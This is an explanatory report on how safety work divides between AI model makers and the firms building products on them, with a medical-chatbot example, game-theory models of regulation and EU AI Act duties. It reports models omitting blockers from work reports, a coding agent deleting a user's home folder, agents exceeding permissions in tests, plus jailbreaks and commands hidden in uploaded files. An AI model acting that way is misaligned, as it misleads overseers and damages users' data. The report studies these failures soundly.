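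The largest omission from enforcement records is the number of violations nobody noticed. A laboratory that bans 1,000 offenders has done very well if there were 1,100 and badly if there were 50,000, but its own records can't show which, because they contain only what it found. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* similarly notes that Anthropic's data on cyberattacks cover only its own models. Skilled attackers may choose another supplier or an open-weight model to avoid being watched, so the figures probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

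Independent testing could give a rough estimate of the share of rule-breaking products that a laboratory catches. If outside testers found 20 products that break a laboratory's rules, and the laboratory had already acted against five of them, that would suggest it catches about a quarter. The true share would be lower if the testers and the laboratory both tend to find the most obvious offenders. PIRG's toy tests resemble the outside testing in this example, but they cover only a handful of products, and the laboratories have not published which toymakers they had already warned or suspended.

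### Mostly reaction, with some prevention

| Customer | Who noticed | Time before action | Sanction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2023 | A journalist | Same day as the report | Account suspended | OpenAI said it would investigate further |
| Delphi, 2024 | Unclear; the bot was public | A few days after launch | Account suspended | The bot closed; Delphi's later supplier is unclear |
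| FoloToy, 2025 | PIRG | One day after the report | Suspended on undisclosed terms | The bear returned within weeks, with GPT-5.1 or Coze |
| Resellers to three Chinese laboratories, 2026 | Anthropic, partly with other companies' help | Not published | Accounts banned | The resellers opened new accounts |
| Belo, 2026 | Apparently Anthropic's automated system | Not published | All accounts suspended | Anthropic restored access after 15 hours |

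The response times make OpenAI look faster because most are counted from when somebody published a report. For parents, it matters more how long Kumma had been giving such answers, which the one-day response time doesn't measure. Anthropic's own systems flagged the problem in two cases, but one concerned the copying of its models and the other was a mistake. Neither is an example of a laboratory finding an integrator's dangerous product before an outsider did.

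Successful prevention is also less likely to become news. If a model refuses a child's question about matches, or a toymaker fixes its product after a private warning, there may be no public record, so five cases can't show how much harm the laboratories prevent. Although dangerous toys still reached the shops, the cases show that a laboratory can act quickly against a customer it can identify.

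## Which safety problems can only the integrator fix?

An integrator can build a dangerous product from a well-behaved model. The integrator decides what the model reads, what actions it can take and who checks the results, and the foundry usually can't make those decisions. The foundry's job is mainly to address dangers that come from the model's capabilities and from which requests it will carry out, whatever the product.

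Suppose a company of eight people sells clinics a medical advice chatbot. When a patient types a question, the company's software looks up the patient's record and the clinic's guidelines, and a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic writes a reply. General information goes straight to the patient, but a nurse must first approve anything that amounts to personal advice. The chatbot can also book appointments.

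### Six choices that the chatbot's maker controls

The first source of problems is the company's standing instructions to the model. The company might tell the model to keep replies short and reassuring because patients complained about long lists of warnings. A patient who takes a blood thinner then asks whether ibuprofen would help her sore back. The model would probably have warned her that the combination can cause serious bleeding, but because of the instruction it may leave the warning out. An instruction never to diagnose can do similar damage if it keeps the model from telling a man with chest pain that he may be having a heart attack.

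The company also chooses the reference documents. Its software searches the clinic's guidelines for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model can summarise a passage accurately and still give bad advice. The guideline may be out of date, or the software may pick the paragraph with the usual dose and miss the next one, which halves the dose for patients with kidney disease. A better model might make the same mistake, because nothing in the text it receives shows that a paragraph is missing.

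Tools and permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. A chatbot that can only read the appointment book may tell a patient the wrong time, but one that can edit the book may cancel her scan. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's account of OpenAI's investigation into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6, working as a coding agent, had unexpectedly deleted files. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch.

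An ordinary request can also lead to a dangerous operation. OpenAI gives the example of asking a coding agent to "clean the folder", which it may do by permanently deleting files. In a clinic, a chatbot asked to "clear her old appointments" might erase part of a patient's history. The company can prevent this by making the chatbot unable to delete anything.

Fine-tuning carries risks that are easy to miss. The company might train the model on 20,000 of a clinic's old replies to teach it the nurses' style. If the nurses always phoned patients about urgent symptoms, the written replies will contain hardly any urgent advice, and the model may learn to treat every symptom as minor. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Once the model has been fine-tuned, the supplier's tests of the original no longer apply to the version patients use, and the company may take on new legal duties for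 having modified it.

Human review works only if reviewers have enough time. If the chatbot drafts 600 pieces of personal advice a day and a nurse needs two minutes to check each one, the clinics need 20 hours of nursing a day. A single nurse working eight hours would have 48 seconds per reply. The software also has to select which replies she sees. It may classify "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" as a general question and send the patient an answer without review.

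When something goes wrong, the company has to find the cause, so it needs a record of the instructions, passages and model version behind the bad reply. If it keeps only the reply, it may correct one document without learning that 40 other patients received the same wrong dose. The supplier can't warn those patients because it doesn't know who they are.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a project is due and ask the recipient to look at an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To refuse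 all such emails, a model would have to refuse ordinary office emails too.

They see the same problem with disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. So they want most defences against misuse placed outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They suspect that people prefer to treat safety as a property of the model because that would be convenient, since a developer could test a model, release it and be liable only if its safety guarantees failed.

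The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude reliance on bad medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. So the essay does not settle who should prevent a wrong dose. But a similar argument about missing information applies. Whether "take two tablets" is safe advice depends on the patient's kidneys and her other medicines, and the model has that information only if the integrator's software supplies it. Still, a model with better medical knowledge should make fewer mistakes in every product. Laboratories test for this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and simulated conversations about mental health.

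Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow some exceptions. They say a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful however they are used. They also accept that a developer may reasonably block all nude images, because a model cannot tell whether the subject consented and few legitimate users would lose much.

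That second concession also supports refusals on biological weapons. A medical chatbot loses almost nothing if its model declines to discuss how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that such refusals would achieve much, because the information was already online, the hard steps were in the laboratory, and most of an attacker's questions would look like ordinary biology.

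The first part of that objection is weaker now that models can do more. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The last part still holds, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. OpenAI has partly addressed this by giving GPT-6 Astra some context and training it to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk.

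The number of integrators is another reason to put these refusals in the model. Suppose 10,000 integrators each built their own filter against requests about biological weapons, and 99% of them did it well. An attacker would still have 100 products to choose from. One refusal in the model covers all 10,000, at least until someone bypasses it. An integrator's faulty dosage guideline, by contrast, harms only that integrator's patients, and better guidelines at the other 9,999 don't help them.

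Improvements to the model can also reduce accidents. OpenAI tested whether its agents would exceed their permissions when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the normal deployment safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. An integrator could get much of that benefit just by switching models. But the test covers only one kind of failure, and a perfectly obedient model will still follow a bad instruction from the clinic.

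### Dividing the work

OpenAI makes both models and products, and its documents separate model-level protections from product-level ones. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) classes training against harmful tasks as a model-level measure. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists the agent's sandbox and network access as product-specific protections. The same division works for the medical chatbot and other integrators' products.

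| Problem | What the model foundry can do | What the integrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A request for help with a biological weapon | Train the model to refuse in every product | Add a filter, though the attacker can try another product |
| A request to probe a computer system for weaknesses | Set what the model refuses by default | Check whether the system's owner has agreed |
| Invented medical facts | Make them rarer | Supply reliable documents and check replies |
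| Commands hidden in a letter that a patient uploads | Train the model to ignore them | Let the software open only that patient's record |
| A dosage guideline with a paragraph missing | Very little | Repair the document search |
| An urgent message at night | Train the model to recognise an emergency | Arrange for somebody to answer |

Many safety problems need work from both the foundry and the integrator. Only the integrator can fix problems where the model lacks a fact that training can't supply, such as the night nurse being off sick, or where the power to do damage is outside the model.

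### How a small change spreads

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) studies cascades, in which the parts of an AI product affect one another. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a second AI service classifies all of this as a mental-health crisis. The software then retrieves a crisis plan and passes it to another model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and her moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report.

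Each part may have done roughly what its maker intended. The database found relevant messages, and the last model followed the plan it received. Testing that model alone would not reveal the problem, and testing the whole chatbot might show that it overreacts but not that the added messages were the cause.

Neumann and Singh describe five kinds of change that a part can make: adding information, altering how the model behaves, bringing in details about the user, removing or blocking material, and changing how the answer looks. Even a change in how the answer looks can matter for safety. If the medical chatbot's designers shorten replies to fit a phone screen, users may have to scroll to see the sentence about when to call an ambulance.

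Different firms often control these parts, and each firm usually sees only its own. The foundry might strengthen its model's warnings in the same month that the chatbot company tells the model to be more reassuring, and neither would know why the replies had become inconsistent. Agents make the cause harder to trace because they may choose their tools during the task, so the parts in use when the product fails may differ from those the company tested.

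The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often cascades cause harm, but the concern seems reasonable. If a reply passes through five parts that each work correctly 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will work only about 90% of the time. Only testing the assembled product can show whether interactions between the parts raise that figure, as when one part catches another's mistake, or lower it.

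### A fix that stayed in Codex

GPT-6.2 has a fault that can be reduced in the product built on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under "Blocker Deception", that in two tests GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who reads a confident report might not realise that part of the job was left undone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

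Those instructions are part of Codex. An integrator that uses GPT-6.2 through the API writes its own, so its product has the model's fault but doesn't automatically get the remedy. If the integrator knows about the problem, it can write similar instructions, but it then has to check that they work in its own product, where the tasks and the other instructions are different.

For the medical chatbot, the equivalent of a missing file might be a failed search of a drug-interaction database. The model could answer from memory without mentioning the failure, and the nurse would see a fluent draft that looked fully checked. The company could tell the model to report failed searches. Having ordinary software add a notice to the draft whenever a search fails would be safer still, because the notice would appear whatever the model wrote.

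OpenAI handled another GPT-6.2 problem in the models themselves. Its tests found that the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem. But any integrator that uses the models gets the change without having to know about it.

The remedy also matters commercially, because some integrators sell coding agents that compete with Codex, which had the remedy from the start. OpenAI did publish the fault, which gave competitors a chance to respond. Laboratories could do more by publishing tested instructions alongside each known fault, or by including them in the API as a default that integrators can change.

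### Joining two safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and medical devices often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare this tradition with how AI laboratories assess their models. They call the laboratories' work "upstream" safety because it examines a model's general abilities before anyone has chosen a use. "Downstream" safety starts from the finished product and the people it could hurt. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can grip a frail resident, while the same robot in a factory may mainly need a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch it off.

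McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case made of linked modules. For the medical chatbot, it might work like this:

1. The foundry argues that the general-purpose model's dangerous abilities are under control, using its own tests and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
2. The chatbot company argues that the model is suitable for medical advice once it has the clinic's documents and any fine-tuning.
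3. The company and the clinic argue that the whole service is safe, including the permissions, the nurse's review and the arrangements for emergencies.
4. A final argument weighs safety against privacy, fairness and the benefits to patients.

The foundry's argument is useful to the company only if it includes the ways the model tends to fail. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method engineers developed for industrial processes. Engineers go through a system with prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than", and ask what each would mean at every step. If the foundry reports that its model sometimes omits obstacles, the company can ask what would happen if the model didn't mention that a drug-interaction search had failed. The company would find that a patient could take a dangerous combination of medicines, and add the automatic notice.

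This is still a research proposal. Faults such as a tendency to omit obstacles are much vaguer than a stuck valve, and someone has to work out what they mean in each product. McDermid and colleagues also warn that it is hard to analyse a component without knowing its use. One of them had this difficulty with an electric car motor, which could drive a single wheel or a whole axle. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so the foundry can't complete the safety case by itself.

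Another difficulty is that safety checks can share weaknesses. Suppose one in 1,000 of the chatbot's draft replies contains a serious error, a second AI check misses one error in 100, and the nurse misses one in 10. If these failures are independent, a serious error reaches a patient once in a million replies. But if the second check uses the same model, it may rely on the same false information that caused the error. If it catches none of the serious errors, the rate rises to one in 10,000. A different model would help, though two models trained on much the same data may miss many of the same errors.

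### Can a small company do this work?

Eight people can do much of this work. They can remove the chatbot's power to delete records, show the nurse the source for each dose, and log what produced each reply. They may know their clinics better than any laboratory could. They can also restrict the product at first, for example to questions about opening hours and repeat prescriptions, until they have tested the rest.

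Finding rare errors takes more work. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one reply in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 test replies with no serious errors. If a clinician takes three minutes to judge each reply, the test would take 150 hours, or almost four weeks of full-time work. The company should repeat at least part of the test whenever it changes the model or rewrites its instructions. That could be often, since OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 only 75 days apart.

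McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering may aim for a failure rate of one in a million or lower. Showing a one-in-a-million rate by testing alone would take about three million replies without a serious error and 150,000 hours of a clinician's time. Even a large company would combine several independent checks and look for problems after launch rather than do this by hand, but it would have specialists to design the checks and enough users to notice a rare fault quickly.

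Small integrators also have trouble getting the information they need. The GPT-6 Astra system card is more than 70 pages long, and an integrator has to work out which results matter for its product. A good average score on health questions doesn't show how the model handles children's doses in one clinic's documents. The integrator can't find out by inspecting the model's training, nor can the foundry inspect the clinic. Clinics may not be able to tell which suppliers have tested their products for safety, since even the makers of prominent AI agents rarely publish safety tests of the finished product.

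Foundries can take over some of the work that is the same for every customer. OpenAI monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, looking for signs that the model is not behaving as intended, so small integrators get some protection without employing anyone. A foundry could also supply a sandbox that is on by default, a standard way to report failed searches, and a one-page list of known faults with each new model. An integrator whose product gives medical advice would still need a clinician to judge that advice and someone to answer when a nurse reports a mistake.

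## How do safety rules for one firm change the effort of the other?

A safety rule that applies only to integrators can make their products less safe. If the maker of a medical chatbot has to meet a set safety standard, the foundry that supplies the model can do less safety work and leave the chatbot company to make up the difference. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that this can leave the product less safe than it would be with no rule, even if every firm complies. They also find that minimum standards for both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer.

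In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the first result to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers. A supplier has less reason to check its ingredients if it knows that every restaurant will check them.

### The game

The basic game has one foundry and one integrator. The foundry first brings the model to a safety level b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². The integrator sees b₀ and then raises safety to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². For both firms, doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

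The finished product earns revenue of r·b₁, so a safer product earns more. The foundry receives a share d of this revenue and the integrator keeps the rest. Their profits are:

- **Foundry:** d·r·b₁ − c₀b₀²
- **Integrator:** (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Safety is a single number on an arbitrary scale, so a level of 0.50 is not a probability or a test score. A rule can set a minimum for b₀, b₁ or both. If either firm stays out, there is no product and both earn nothing.

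The way to solve the game is to start with the last move. Once the foundry has chosen b₀, each extra unit of safety brings the integrator (1 − d)·r and costs it 2c₁(b₁ − b₀). The two are equal when

b₁ = b₀ + (1 − d)·r / 2c₁.

So without a rule the integrator adds the same amount of safety whatever the foundry has done. If the law sets a minimum m that is higher than this b₁, the integrator goes up to m and stops. It does so only if its revenue covers the cost, which requires (1 − d)·r·m to be at least c₁(m − b₀)². Rearranged, the condition for taking part is

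b₀ ≥ m − √((1 − d)·r·m / c₁).

The foundry can anticipate all this. Without a rule, each unit it adds raises final safety by one unit, which brings the foundry d·r and costs it 2c₀b₀, so it chooses b₀ = d·r / 2c₀. If a rule sets a minimum for the integrator, the foundry can instead invest just enough to keep the integrator in the market, or nothing if the integrator can stay in without help. It chooses whichever option is more profitable.

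### An example with numbers

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The formulas then give the following results.

| Rule | Foundry adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Foundry's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Integrator-only minimum of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Integrator-only minimum of 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
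| Integrator-only minimum of 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Foundry-only minimum of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Minimums of 0.50 (foundry) and 1.00 (integrator) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The minimum of 0.38 gives the foundry a reason to stop its safety work, even though the firms would reach 0.50 without the rule. If the foundry did nothing and there were no rule, the integrator would still add only 0.25, and the foundry would lose half the revenue from every unit it failed to supply. With the rule, the integrator has to fill the gap up to 0.38. The foundry then saves its whole cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.06 in revenue, which is half of the 0.12 lost. It gains 0.0025, while the integrator's costs more than double.

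The same calculation shows when a minimum that applies only to the integrator backfires. If the foundry invests nothing and the integrator just complies with a minimum of m, the foundry earns m/2, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing as before whenever m is above 0.375. The integrator at least breaks even doing all the work alone as long as m/2 is at least m², which is true up to 0.50. So any integrator-only minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the minimum itself. Below 0.375 the foundry still invests as before, and at 0.50 or above the rule guarantees at least the safety the firms would have reached without it.

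The width of this range is d·r / 4c₀ when the integrator can afford to do all the work. It is 0.125 in the example, and would be 0.05 if the foundry's share of the revenue were 20%. A foundry with a small share also does little of the safety work, so it has less to withdraw.

Stricter integrator-only rules do raise safety. At a minimum of 0.60, the foundry invests just enough to stop the integrator from leaving, and the integrator works for no profit. The foundry earns more than it did with no rule. At 1.00, final safety is as high as it is when both firms have a minimum, so in this example a single strict rule would achieve the regulator's aim. In practice, however, an integrator with no profit could not survive an unexpected bill. A foundry would also have a financial reason to lobby for rules that apply only to its customers. Laufer and colleagues note that such rules often leave the foundry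 better off because it can squeeze the integrator's earnings.

A safety minimum that applies only to the foundry can't backfire in this game, because the integrator still adds its usual 0.25. However, the foundry pays for the improvement but has to share the revenue from it, and its profit falls by a third. It would withdraw its model if the minimum were above about 0.68, so such a rule can't raise final safety beyond about 0.93.

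With minimums of 0.50 and 1.00, both firms earn more than without any rule. A voluntary agreement to invest the same amounts would have failed. Once the foundry had invested 0.50, the integrator would have earned more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.50, and the foundry would have expected this and invested less itself. Under the rule, each firm can rely on the other to invest the agreed amount.

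### How general is the result?

Laufer and colleagues prove that some integrator-only minimum backfires in every game of this form, as long as each firm receives some of the revenue. This minimum is always below the safety level the firms would reach without a rule, and Laufer and colleagues call such a rule "weak". A regulator might set a weak rule because it wants to catch careless firms without troubling the others, or because it doesn't know how safe current products are.

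A second theorem shows that slightly raising the safety minimums for both firms can always benefit both. The regulator sets the foundry's minimum slightly above its unregulated level and raises the minimum for the finished product by twice as much. In the example, minimums of 0.26 and 0.52 would increase each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.1924.

In the later version of the paper, the firms can invest in performance as well as safety. A weak integrator-only rule can still backfire whenever both firms would put some money into each without regulation. This is true even when work on safety makes performance more expensive, up to a limit. The theorem about mutual gains needs a further condition, because if the two kinds of work make each other much cheaper, the firms already have strong reasons to do both, and the small increases may not raise their profits.

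So far the revenue split has been fixed. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the split varied, and tested three ways for the firms to agree on one after learning the rule. Some rules backfired under all three. In one example with a minimum of 0.49, the split with the highest total profit gives the foundry about 88% of revenue, up from 50%. The foundry then invests 0.245, final safety is 0.49 and the integrator earns nothing.

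But bargaining reduces the problem. With a minimum of 0.38, the firms could cut the foundry's share to just under 48%, and the foundry would then prefer to keep investing. If the firms always choose the split with the highest total profit, the formulas imply that a minimum backfires only between about 0.44 and 0.50, instead of between 0.375 and 0.50.

Both versions also include an example with one foundry and three integrators in different fields. In the first version, a minimum of 1.2 for every integrator lowered safety in two of the three fields and lowered the total across all three. In the later version, safety fell in all three fields. A minimum for the foundry alone raised safety slightly everywhere. Combining the two minimums kept that gain and improved the least safe product without backfiring.

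These examples use chosen numbers, so they don't show how often real rules would backfire. They do point to a practical difficulty with a single standard for all integrators. A minimum that is demanding for a toy maker may already be exceeded by a maker of hospital software, and the foundry sells the same model to both.

### An older problem of shared effort

The economist Bengt Holmström described the underlying problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Several people produce something together and share the income, and nobody can observe how much each contributed. A person who works harder puts in all of the extra effort but receives only part of the extra income, so the team does too little. Holmström proved that no way of dividing all of the income among the members solves this.

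The unregulated game has the same fault. An extra unit of safety brings in 1, of which each firm receives 0.50. Each firm therefore stops at 0.25 units, where another unit would cost it as much as the 0.50 it receives. Their combined profit would be highest if each provided 0.50 units.

Holmström's remedy was a penalty on the whole team, paid to somebody outside it. Suppose both firms lose all their revenue unless final safety reaches 1.00. If they choose their efforts at the same time, contributions of 0.50 each are stable, because a firm that did less would lose everything. But a foundry finishes its model before the integrator starts work. It can invest 0.29 and rely on the integrator to add the other 0.71, because the integrator would otherwise earn nothing. The joint penalty then has the same result as an integrator-only minimum of 1.00.

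A separate minimum for the foundry prevents this, but the regulator has to know how safe the model was before the integrator changed it. Holmström assumed that nobody could observe individual contributions, so rules for both firms work only if someone can test the foundry's model separately from the finished product.

Private contracts might also help. Laufer and colleagues interpret the gains from regulation as a sign that a fixed revenue share is a poor contract for this kind of work, but they leave other contracts to future research. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related argument about who should pay for harm. Drawing on Steven Shavell's 1987 work on the economics of accidents, it argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that bears none of the losses is likely to do too little.

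### Does safety earn money?

Customers have often not paid more for a safer product, although the game assumes that they do. Arbel (2026) recalls in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956, as part of a safety campaign led by Robert McNamara, and gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Buyers of AI products may care about safety but still be unable to pay for it, because few makers publish tests of the finished product.

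Integrator-only rules can backfire only if the foundry already does safety work for commercial reasons, which weakens the case for fearing them. If safety had no commercial value, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, and a minimum for the integrator could only make the product safer. Foundries are more likely to do safety work for commercial reasons in markets like banking and health care, where customers ask about safety before they buy, than in the market for cheap toys.

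### Can both firms measure it, and can one replace the other?

In the game, the integrator knows exactly how safe the model is when it arrives, but real integrators have much less information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

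In the example, the minimum of 0.38 no longer backfires if the integrator has to commit to its own effort without seeing the foundry's contribution. If the foundry secretly cuts its work, the integrator doesn't fill the gap, and the foundry loses revenue or the product fails the standard. Both firms therefore go back to adding 0.25. But an integrator that can't measure the model also can't be sure that its product complies.

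The game also assumes that a unit of safety from one firm can replace a unit from the other. This is roughly true of filters against abusive language, which either firm can build. But integrators' own filters can't easily replace a model's refusals to help with biological weapons, so if a foundry cut that work, the loss could be larger than in the game. And only the integrator can correct a clinic's dosage guidelines, so a rule that makes it do so takes no useful work away from the foundry.

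Finally, an integrator in the game can only add safety, whereas real fine-tuning can also weaken it, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge.

### Who else loses when a product fails?

The profits in the example leave out harm to people outside the sale. If a chatbot for landlords mishandles a gas leak, the neighbours may be hurt too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the general problem: a developer that slows down to invest in safety falls behind competitors, while the benefits go to society at large.

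Counting these losses changes which rule is best. Suppose each unit of safety also spares outsiders 0.50 of harm. The total benefit of a unit is then 1.50, and the best outcome is for each firm to add 0.75, for a final level of 1.50. With minimums at those levels, each firm would earn 0.1875, the same as without any rule. If each unit spared outsiders more than 0.50 of harm, the best rule would leave the firms worse off than no rule, and they would have reason to oppose it. The finding that regulation can benefit everyone is therefore most useful for modest improvements, and it doesn't mean firms will welcome rules strict enough to protect the public from a very large risk.

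### What if the integrator can change supplier?

With only one foundry, the integrator has to accept whatever level of safety that foundry provides. Suppose a second foundry offers the same revenue split but still invests 0.25. Under a minimum of 0.38, the integrator would earn 0.1875 with the second foundry and only 0.046 with the first, which invests nothing, so it would switch. Such competition could prevent backfiring if integrators can recognise the safer model and switch to it cheaply. But a foundry sets one level of safety for thousands of customers, and it may not change that level for a few small ones. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among foundries and among integrators as open questions.

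### A later model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) addresses the second question with a model in which one foundry supplies several integrators that compete for the same customers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The foundry first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each integrator. The integrators add their own training and choose how much to sell. Accidents cost the integrators money. More training data makes accidents rarer, though each extra batch helps less than the last.

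Minimum standards never reduce safety in this model, whichever firm they apply to. Tsoy says the result differs from Laufer and colleagues' because they use a simpler cost function and don't model competition and bargaining directly. The treatment of bargaining can't fully explain the difference, because some rules still reduced safety when Laufer and colleagues simulated bargaining over revenue shares.

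The integrator's behaviour seems to matter more. In Tsoy's model, each integrator aims for a fixed total amount of safety. If that total is equivalent to 100 batches of training data, the integrator adds 60 when the foundry supplies 40, and 40 when the foundry supplies 60. The integrator does this without a rule, so a required total of at least 80 changes nothing and gives the foundry no new way to save money. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the integrator adds a fixed amount and makes up a shortfall only when the law requires it.

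The effect also depends on when the firms make their deal. In Tsoy's model, the foundry negotiates its fee after it has invested, so an integrator that faces higher safety costs can offer to pay less. The foundry then bears part of any cost it passes on. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on the split before either invests.

Which model fits better depends on how integrators test. A chatbot company that keeps testing until serious errors are rarer than one in 1,000 behaves like the integrators in Tsoy's model. If it runs the same three-day check on every AI model, it behaves like those in Laufer and colleagues' model. Many small firms probably work more like this, because a fixed check is easier to budget for than a fixed result.

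Tsoy still finds that the foundry may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every integrator, but each negotiates separately and pays for only part of its own benefit. The integrators would gain if they all paid the foundry to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. Competition pushes each integrator to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but it also reduces integrators' earnings and can lower total investment.

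The foundry invests more in safety when integrators pay a flat subscription than when they pay per token, because per-token fees discourage use and leave less profit to share. Very strict rules can also backfire by making integrators give up on AI or driving the foundry out of the market.

Tsoy also considers a foundry that has to pay for accidents. If a regulator only moves some of the existing costs from integrators to the foundry, the foundry raises its fees to match and neither firm changes its safety work. This result assumes that the firms can negotiate the integrator's safety work as well as the fee, which would be difficult for a foundry with thousands of small customers. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, for which a foundry's own safeguards matter most.

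### Several foundries and open models

In a brief extension, Tsoy argues that if switching is costly, a second foundry would lower fees without changing how much the firms invest in safety. Without that cost, price competition would leave the foundries no profit. An available open-weight model has a similar effect, because an integrator can threaten to switch to it when negotiating. If integrators do switch, total safety is generally lower, because they lose the benefit of the foundry's further training.

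Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study how a foundry decides how open to make its model. Openness runs from 0 (not released) to 1 (completely open), and a regulator penalises models that fall below a set level. A more open model is cheaper for an integrator to improve but more expensive for it to run. If the firms split the revenue from a closed model equally and running costs are low (0.1 in the paper's units), then under the paper's formula the integrator improves performance by about 0.06 at an openness of 0.2 and by 0.45 at an openness of 1.

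The foundry can have the opposite interests. A foundry with a strong model generally prefers to keep it closed and charge for access, while one with a weak model may open it partly so that integrators will improve it. Whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition of "open" would change the foundry's decision depends on how good its model already is.

Competition among integrators can undo the benefits of openness. Qiu and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Xu and others in which partial openness leads early integrators to hold back improvements to outcompete later ones. The foundry, the integrators and consumers are all worse off than if the AI model were closed. Both theoretical models concern performance, so the extra effort that openness encourages need not go into safety.

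## Whom does the law hold responsible?

European law puts most of the duties for a finished AI product on the company that sells it, and requires the model foundry to supply information and help. The newest American state laws on advanced AI apply only to the largest foundries. In both Europe and the United States, an injured person may be able to sue either the seller or the foundry, and courts have barely begun to decide how to divide the blame.

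Suppose a 20-person company in Dublin rents a model and sells a recruitment tool that ranks people by their job applications. A supermarket chain uses the tool to choose which 50 of 2,000 applicants to interview. A year later, somebody notices that the tool marks applicants down for long breaks from work, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage.

### Three roles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats the foundry as the provider of a general-purpose model and the Dublin company as the provider of an AI system. The supermarket chain is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system.

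Model providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises them), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give integrators a separate set of documents without waiting for a request. These cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, what an integrator needs to connect to it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

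The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The foundry must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the code names four risks every such foundry must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unfair hiring is not among them, so a foundry could handle all four well and still supply the model inside a biased recruitment tool.

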